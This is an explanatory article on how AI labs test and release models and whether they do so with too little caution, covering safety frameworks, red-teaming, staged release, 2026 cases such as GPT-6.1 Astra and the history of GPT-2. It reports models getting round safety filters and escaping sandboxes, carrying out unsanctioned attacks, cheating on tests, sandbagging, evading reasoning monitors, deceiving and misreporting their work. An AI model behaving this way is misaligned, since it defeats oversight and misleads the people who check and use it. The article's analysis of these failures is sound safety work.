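# Whether AI labs release new models with too little caution

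## What a lab does between training a model and releasing it

An AI lab is a company that builds large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the lab adjusts during training until the model can hold a conversation, write software or carry out long tasks with little supervision. The lab could sell access as soon as training ends, but it first tests the model, adds protections and decides who may use it. Labs differ in how long they spend on these steps, whom they tell about the dangers they find, and who gets the model first. People disagree about whether labs generally take enough care during this period.

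### From the end of training to release

On September 1, 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, released one new model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 200 pages and makes it possible to follow the model most of the way. (A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's safety tests and safeguards.)

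Training has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the lab shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the lab wants. This includes safety training, in which the model learns, for instance, to refuse to help with a weapon. During training, Anthropic saves snapshots of the model and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. It begins testing the snapshots before a final version exists. At this point only the lab can stop the model's development, since outsiders may not know that the model exists. Labs do sometimes stop training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, after AI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into another company's systems.

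Next, the lab uses the model internally. A model with access to the company's code and computers can do damage there, and thieves may steal the weights. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), employees could not use GPT-6 Astra until it passed an evaluation of its alignment, roughly whether it does what people intend and keeps within its limits. Internal use also gives the lab evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

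An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A lab's safety framework is its published set of rules on which test results require which safeguards before the lab proceeds. Anthropic's framework sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic regards any score above 0.80 as notable. On a test of designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, the model met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the lower threshold, treated it as if it had, and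 judged that it had not crossed the higher one. An evaluation therefore rarely stops a release by itself, but it can require safeguards, and the lab then holds the release until it is satisfied that they are good enough.

In red-teaming, testers try to make the model behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defence planned catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, then scored that help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The specialists mostly worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would hide what the model could do. Much of the evidence behind a release is similar expert opinion, sometimes sharply divided, about a version the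 public will never use.

Outside testers see some of the work a lab does before release. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* shows that this is usual in the industry. Anthropic also gave versions of the model to outside evaluators, including METR, a research group that tests advanced models. One outside evaluator found the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and reported it publicly.

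Outside testers inform the decision to release a model but cannot veto it. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they work without uniform rules, on unequal terms with the companies they assess, and sometimes with conflicts of interest. Any power they have comes from publishing their findings, so the terms of their access matter a good deal. Apollo Research, one of four groups that agreed in November 2026 to work inside OpenAI, may publish two reports. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding that is merely unwelcome.

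Very few people decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the release plans that depend on it. They record that judgment in a risk report, which covers all the company's models and appears every three to six months; a system card accompanies each release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar dangers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.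 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

A lab publishes the system card when it releases the model, so most people outside the company get their first detailed account of the dangers when the model is already out. Not every developer writes a system card, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven.

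The US government has no regular part in this process unless a lab invites it. In August 2026 the White House finalized a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but taking part is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later officials had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

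### The forms of release, and which of them a lab can undo

A general release makes a model available to any customer or member of the public. A restricted release, which often comes first, is limited to users the lab has chosen and vetted. Anthropic did both at once in September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

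In both cases the weights stay on computers that the lab controls, and users send requests over the internet. The lab can therefore tighten the safeguards later, close an account or withdraw the model entirely. A government can also force a lab to cut off access. Access to the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for that pair's system card. Withdrawing a model prevents only future use, so it would not recover records that someone had already used the model to steal from a hospital's network.

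Staged release means widening access to a model step by step, or releasing weaker versions before the full one. The second meaning is older. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. The term is now used more loosely, as the forum post *Staged release* points out. A lab may start with a small number of users, or at first leave out certain functions, such as letting customers train the model further. *Staged release* suggests that staging adds little when each model is only slightly better than the last and the lab tests and monitors well. It considers staging more valuable where testing is poor or where a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible. That last condition was hypothetical when the post appeared, but it is less so now. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human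 guidance, and it planned to give the most advanced of these abilities to a small group of testers first.

Releasing open weights is different because the lab cannot take back the copies or see what people do with them. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. A lab can release weights in stages, but it cannot undo a stage once it has happened. A mistake that a lab could fix within a week in a hosted model lasts indefinitely in an open one, which is a reason to require more certainty before release. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, and it can happen before any release.

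### What the dispute is about

Critics and defenders of the labs tend to argue about three claims, which are easy to run together.

One view is that a lab is careless if it skips an extended safety process, meaning weeks or months of testing, outside review and added safeguards between the end of training and general release. Some dangers appear only when skilled people look for them at length, safeguards take time to build, and a lab that has not looked for dangers cannot claim to know whether they exist. Others reply that time is a poor measure of care. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews, its head of preparedness said that automated testing had helped it to strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. A deeper objection is that tests before release are poor predictors of how a model will behave in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research,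 a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, told NPR, in a report carried by WUSF, that it is very hard to draw conclusions from results much beyond the settings of the test. Some conclude that labs should practise iterative deployment, releasing successive models early so that labs and society can learn from their use. Whether skipping the longer process is careless depends on what another month of testing would find.

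Some people also argue that developers should start public discussion of a powerful model's downsides before they release it, and that a system card published on the day of release comes too late for that. They say that the people who would bear the harm deserve a say, and that schools, legislators and the maintainers of vulnerable software need time to prepare. Critics could respond that people have little to discuss until they can try the model, and that a warning may draw attention to the danger or promote the product. This claim is separate from the first, since a lab could warn the public and then test for only a week, or test for six months without warning anyone.

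The third claim is that labs delay releases mainly for the sake of reputation, because a long and visible safety process makes the lab look responsible and its product look formidable. Defenders of delay may answer that it is a costly signal, an action that shows good faith because a lab without any would not give up so much to take it. That answer works only if the lab really loses something by waiting. A related complaint is that a cautious lab merely gives ground to its rivals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy raises the concern that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Whatever its motive for delaying, though, a lab may use the time to find a serious flaw, or it may find nothing.

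### Four yardsticks for "insufficiently cautious"

People who call a release reckless, or defend it as responsible, are often measuring by different standards. There are at least four in use.

The most fundamental standard for judging a release compares expected harm with expected benefit. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A lab has released too early if further work would have reduced expected harm by more than the benefits lost by waiting. Nobody knows these numbers, especially for rare catastrophes, which may account for most of the expected harm. It is also unclear what to compare the release with. If a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, another adds little risk (its marginal risk is low), even if the total risk from all such models is unacceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's risk reports cover both marginal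 and total risk, so the company can declare the industry's overall risk too high and still proceed.

A second standard is the lab's own published rules. Compliance with these is far easier to check, and a lab that breaks a promise is at least accountable for that. But the lab writes the rules and can change them, and a lab that promises little will seldom break its promises. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

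A lab's caution can also be judged against what comparable labs do. Courts and professions often judge negligence in roughly this way, by asking what a competent practitioner would have done. But if every lab hurries, none will look careless by this standard. The comparison works best where good practice is settled, and Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus for the most advanced AI; some of the labs' emerging habits may even undermine established methods of managing risk.

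California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's AI Act both apply to the largest models. Judging by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written to satisfy them, these laws require a company to publish an account of how it manages severe risks, report on each covered model, and notify the authorities of serious incidents. Neither law requires a lab to get a licence before releasing a model. California's act does bind a lab to the framework it publishes under the act, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a legal document separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), expects California's application of the act to affect AI governance well beyond the state. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary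 commitments rather than a law (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

A release can do well by some of the four yardsticks and badly by others. Suppose a lab tests a model for three weeks and then releases it to everyone. The model stayed below every threshold in the lab's framework, rivals usually test for two weeks, and the lab has published all the documents the law requires. The lab has done well by three yardsticks. But if another month of red-teaming would have cut expected harm by $300 million, while the delay in benefits would have cost users $100 million, the release was careless by the first yardstick. A reader couldn't tell this from the documents the lab published. Conversely, a lab with unusually strict rules might skip a promised test on a model weaker than several already on the market. It would have broken its word, and perhaps the law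 if the promise was in its legal framework, but it would have added almost nothing to anyone's risk and still tested more than its competitors.

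## What testing before release finds, and what extra time adds

Whether another month of testing would find a flaw depends on how well the flaw is hidden and how much effort skilled testers put into looking for it.

### How a hidden flaw comes to light

Testers can't determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, so they have to draw them out by trial, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a task may have the ability but lack the right instructions or tools. Testers therefore put the model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, search the web or split a long job into steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models, once spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a leading model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the model's success rate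 on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. Without those two weeks of work, testers would have recorded the lower rate, and a lab relying on it might have wrongly judged the model to be below a threshold in its safety framework.

Testers also attack the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of them. AISI's staff, posing as attackers, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by the time of the report, but the work involved had grown. For one leading model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a trick that was already public. Jailbreaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method of attack.

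Both of those attacks concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and very little in open-weight models. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. Robustness depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences, so extra time before release helps if the lab spends it on safeguards.

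The last method is to read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, because a test score doesn't show how the model earned it. This is how AISI found that models cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder describes models that searched online for the solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the testing software for answers.

Reading the records of finished tests can also reveal flaws in those tests. In 2026, UK AI Security Institute staff discovered that an agent under evaluation had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They stopped all related evaluations within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, they reviewed the existing records of all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading, and identified 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 10 runs.

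### A simple model of the search

Suppose that a model has one particular flaw, and that each hour of skilled work has the same small chance of exposing it, however long the testers have been looking. Let t be the total effort in tester-days, and let λ (lambda) be the rate at which testers come across the flaw, so that they need 1/λ tester-days on average. Divide t into n short slices. The testers miss the flaw in any one slice with probability 1 − λt/n, and they miss it in all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance that they have found the flaw is therefore

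1 − e^(−λt).

If testers find a certain flaw on average once in 40 tester-days, five testers have a 46% chance of finding it in one working week (25 tester-days) and a 98% chance in six weeks (150 tester-days). Thirty testers would reach the same 98% in one week. A lab that tests for one week may therefore have been more careful than a lab that tests for five weeks, and an outsider can't tell from the dates alone which was more careful.

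The first week of the five testers' work adds 46 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, and the sixth adds about two, so a long delay adds little for flaws of this kind. If a rarer flaw takes 1,000 tester-days to find on average, the same five people have only a 14% chance of finding it in six weeks, and the sixth week adds nearly as much as the first. Someone who worries mostly about rare and catastrophic flaws has reason to want much more testing, but also to doubt that a few more weeks will be enough to find them or rule them out.

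The same arithmetic determines how reassuring a clean result should be. Suppose the testers start by giving each flaw a 50% chance of existing. If five of them find nothing in a week, they should still put the chance that the easier flaw exists at 35%. After six weeks of finding nothing, they should put it at 2%. For the rarer flaw, six weeks of finding nothing lowers the chance only to 46%.

Many more people search for flaws after a model's general release. If a thousand users each spend a day trying to break the model, and are as good at it as the testers, they have a 63% chance of finding the rare flaw. Supporters of iterative deployment can point to this as the reason to release early, since no lab employs that many testers. But this larger search is also dangerous, because some of those users will not tell the lab what they have found.

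Real searches differ from the model in several ways. Testers try their best ideas first, so λ falls as they run out of them. Thirty people working for one week will also duplicate more of each other's work than five people working for six weeks. And λ varies widely between AI models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost to an attacker of jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

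Some work also has to happen in sequence, because a lab can't test a repair until it has made one. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked, because the version it was testing had a configuration problem. Another round of testing at the end might have helped with that, but more testers at the start would not have.

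### How much time and access testers get

The best-known evidence about shrinking test periods comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report based on interviews with eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with newer models, in some cases less than a week. One of the newer models was o3, which was designed to reason at length before answering. TechBriefly (2025) recounted that sources in the same interviews said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

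If a danger takes two months to find on average, a week of the same work will find it about one time in nine. The comparison is suggestive but far from a measurement, because the sources were anonymous and nobody has published how many people tested either model or how many hours they worked. A danger that took two months to notice in GPT-4 might also take much less time to find now that testers know to look for it.

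OpenAI pointed to automation in its reply and also said that it tested near-final versions of its models. Automation is a reasonable but partial answer. Running a thousand automated attacks overnight increases t without delaying the release, but automated tests mostly check for problems their designers have already thought of, and the dangers that took two months to surface in GPT-4 may not have been among them. Testing a near-final version can miss the effects of late changes, which can be large, as when an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update.

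A fixed launch date can also leave less time for testing. Windows Central cited a 2024 report that OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party for the original GPT-4o before its safety team had run the tests. An unnamed source said the company "basically failed at the process."

Outside evaluators were still complaining about short testing windows in the summer of 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they got days with a model where they used to get weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and the lab caps the number of requests on that connection, so they reach the cap before they can finish a large evaluation. In the search model, thirty testers who share a cap meant for five do roughly the work of five.

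Good tests have also become expensive. When every leading model scores 95% on a test of hacking skill, the test is no longer useful for comparing them, and evaluators have to build a harder one. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody had published. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws on the market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

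Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed most of these difficulties to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator who demands six weeks for testing may be given no access at all.

Some evaluators think the debate over how many weeks to test a model before release focuses on the wrong period. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should begin work during training. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. Besides reviewing a model before each new stage of use, it now asks for a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence is good enough to proceed, and accepts that this slows its releases.

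### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The most detailed recent example of tests stopping a release is that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026.

In August, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also had to strengthen its protections against misuse for hacking before releasing the model in September. Extra time before a release often goes into building protections like these, and the search model does not include that work.

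Tests of GPT-6 Astra gave mixed results on whether it kept to its instructions. OpenAI found that it was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at doing only what the user had permitted. AISI, which also tested the model before release, got a worrying result in simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of runs for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway.

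AISI cautioned that OpenAI's usual safeguards were switched off for these tests and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Even so, two competent groups studied the same model and formed different impressions of the same trait. Another month of either group's tests might not have revealed what the other group saw.

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation or report well enough to users on the work it had done. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, gave more detail. The model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI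 pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did worse on two safety evaluations, which The Wall Street Journal did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

The model was less "lazy", in OpenAI's term: it gave up less often before finishing a task, an improvement that customers care about. Jain described a trade-off between this and staying within scope. Such a trade-off could arise if training rewards finished work. An agent that finds a folder locked can stop and ask or look for another way in, and the reward may encourage it to look for another way in, along with encouraging ordinary persistence. OpenAI had not established that this was the cause and said it would investigate.

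OpenAI does not seem to have needed a long search to find these problems, because the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's own evaluations. OpenAI had responded differently to a similar result with GPT-5.6, which it released despite finding that the model had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Between the two decisions, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and there was a series of smaller incidents. Beaumont reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models only a week before the announcement. The same finding can stop a release or only be reported in the system card, depending on the lab's standard for release.

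Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Several commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. He also warned that a lab can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without fixing the underlying problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for enforceable regulation.

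OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on sale, and seven weeks later, on November 17, it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviewed the new model's system card. On most alignment evaluations it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI had undone much of the regression. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Part of OpenAI's response was to expand its monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

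thezvi took the level scores as a sign of lost ground, on the view that tests become more misleading as models improve while the stakes rise. That may be too harsh on a model that cleared a higher bar than its predecessors had faced. Without scores for GPT-6.1 on the same tests, though, outsiders can't tell how much the seven weeks repaired.

### What longer testing misses

The search model assumes that a flaw can be found on every day of testing. That assumption fails if an AI model recognises tests and behaves better during them. The λ for its bad behaviour is zero for as long as it recognises the tests, so six months of these tests would find no more than an afternoon would. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

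A model might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi's best guess was that the model had detected that it was being tested and underperformed. But the two groups may have set different tasks, and the difference in scores alone can't show which explanation is right. AISI reported in 2025 that models could underperform subtly when told to, but that it had not caught one doing so unprompted. Its detection methods, which included checking a model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging, worked less well on a larger model with a complicated task. More realistic tests and evidence from the lab's own everyday use of the model would help.

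Other dangers arise only after testing ends, because outside programmers build better scaffolds that let the same model do more. On a standard set of software problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but for years a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation in a good one. Testing at release measures only what a model can do with the tools available that month, so the lab needs to test again later, though by then it cannot recall any weights it has published.

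Testers also cannot try uses they have not thought of. Most tests examine one agent working on one task, but customers may run hundreds together. Baronchelli's research suggests that agents in groups can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face incident. To find such behaviour before release, a lab would have to test large groups of agents in varied settings, and to choose those settings it would have to guess how people will use the agents.

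## Warning the public before release

Besides testing a model, a lab can share its concerns with outsiders before a general release and let them look for dangers and defences that its staff have missed.

### The argument and what it requires

The argument for warning the public is that a developer should publish a new model's downsides before release, invite discussion, and let that discussion affect what it does. The developer is the first to learn what the model can do, and for some weeks or months hardly anyone else knows. Other people will bear much of the harm if someone misuses the model, and they need time to respond. Once the model is out, it is too late to decide whether to release it or on what terms.

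Strictly, only the release of open weights is irreversible. A lab can withdraw a hosted model, but by then customers may depend on it and rivals may have matched it. The argument for warning the public also combines two aims, giving people time to prepare and giving them a say in the decision. A lab that announces a dangerous model with a fixed launch date achieves only the first, because people have a say only if the lab is willing to change its plans.

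Even a sincere warning helps only organisations that hear it, can act on it, and do so in time. Suppose half of the organisations at risk hear the warning, half of those have the staff and money to act, and half of those finish before attackers get a comparable model. Then one organisation in eight is better protected. If the warning reached every organisation, the share would rise only to one in four.

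The developer doesn't fully control how much time people have to prepare. That time runs from the warning until attackers can first use a model of similar power, whether the developer releases it, a thief steals it or somebody else builds one. If a lab holds a model back for nine months and another group publishes an equivalent after six, defenders have had six months. A warning can even shorten this time. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that the hard part of technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all. He meant this as praise for a lab that had alerted the world to a danger, but competitors also learn from the demonstration that the effort will pay off.

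### GPT-2 and its four stages

Howard was referring to OpenAI, which announced a language model called GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more in fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

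OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give the AI community more time to discuss what such systems would mean. It also urged governments to track the spread and social effects of AI more systematically. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure it was right. In February it set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it announced a plan to release the model in stages.

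| 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a paper and a list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of text from all four sizes, and began sharing the two largest models with chosen partners |
| August | 774 million | Reported the partners' early results, and published a standard contract for sharing models |
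| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text, and further results |

Four outside institutions studied the larger models during these months and measured some risks that had been guesses in February. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects a human and the model working together.

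The Cornell team then compared the credibility of three sizes of the model. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the 355-million version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. Staged release is supposed to work this way, with measurements at each size informing the decision about the next. But the measurement was rough. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the team surveyed people about the three sizes on different dates, with 125 people for each version in the first round, so the 0.19-point gap between the two largest versions may partly reflect who answered on which day.

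Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 by training versions of it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Each version produced synthetic propaganda for its ideology. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was actually misusing GPT-2, but it conceded that it could not see every threat.

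Detection is harder than the raw accuracy suggests. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and a detector judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 9,500 of the machine's posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts are false positives. With 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flagged posts would be the machine's. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need between 99.9% and 99.99% accuracy, and in November it recommended combining detectors with human judgment, data about where a text came from, and public education.

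### Replication, and the case for releasing at once

By late August anyone could download a model as large as the full GPT-2. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience in language modelling, had built it with about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. *OpenGPT-2* reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. The students released the model because they thought that many others could do the same and that people needed such models to fight generated text. The public therefore had about six months between warning and exposure, although OpenAI waited until November to publish the original. To make their copy, the students had also rebuilt the training data that OpenAI withheld, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still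 downloading that dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

Replication was not always so easy. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI's strategy. He decided against it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. His *Addendum* to the announcement reports that his copy was far weaker than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a long passage, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but small differences in his training set-up had spoiled the result. He thought he could fix them, but still kept the model private because a stronger group might use it as a shortcut. Discussion before release did change a decision here, but it was Leahy's rather than OpenAI's.

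OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security for when a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker and waits for a repair before publishing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that hardly any of this applied to GPT-2, because no company could repair the public's readiness to believe a fake article and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The EFF also argued that waiting would not lower the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while everyone else stayed ignorant of it. It complained that OpenAI had offered a list of bullet points instead of a proper risk assessment, and had let a few journalists but no academics try the full model, which left outsiders unable to check headlines about a robot apocalypse.

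OpenAI answered part of this criticism by sharing the larger models with research partners from May onwards, and later by completing the release. But it could do nothing about the fact that nobody could repair the flaw. By warning about GPT-2, OpenAI was asking the whole public to become more sceptical, and the public cannot do that by a deadline the way a software company can release a patch.

Some critics wanted labs to warn the public without withholding the model. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are much harder to fool with a doctored picture. Zhang concluded that the best defence against a deceptive technology is for as many people as possible to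 see what it can do, and that published code spreads this knowledge further than a research blog. He would have accepted at most a short delay with a fixed end date.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He argued that people can learn to doubt photographs because they mostly use them to support what they say in words, but that doubting all written text would damage online conversation. Websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might talk only in small groups they trust. Zelikman expected copies of GPT-2 within months and did not think it would break the internet, but he valued the delay as practice on a low-stakes case and as a chance for lawmakers to respond. He set no end date for the delay because he knew of no period within which lawmakers and researchers could be relied on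 to deal with the problem. OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media that June.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, made the technical case for early release. It introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole news article to fit a given headline, date and publication. Readers rated its versions of propaganda articles as more trustworthy than the human originals. The team then gave several models 5,000 examples of Grover's writing and tested how well they could tell it from real news. Grover was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other detectors. A generator leaves statistical traces in its choice of words, and a model that makes the same choices is well placed to detect them, so defenders lose their best tool if only attackers have the generator.

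During a staged release, a public that has only the smaller versions of a model is worse at spotting text from the full one, although it is better off than with nothing. When the largest Grover wrote the articles, that same version detected them 92% of the time, the middle version 80% and the smallest 71%. A detector trained on only a few of the largest model's articles did no better than chance, but adding articles by the middle version raised its accuracy to around 78%.

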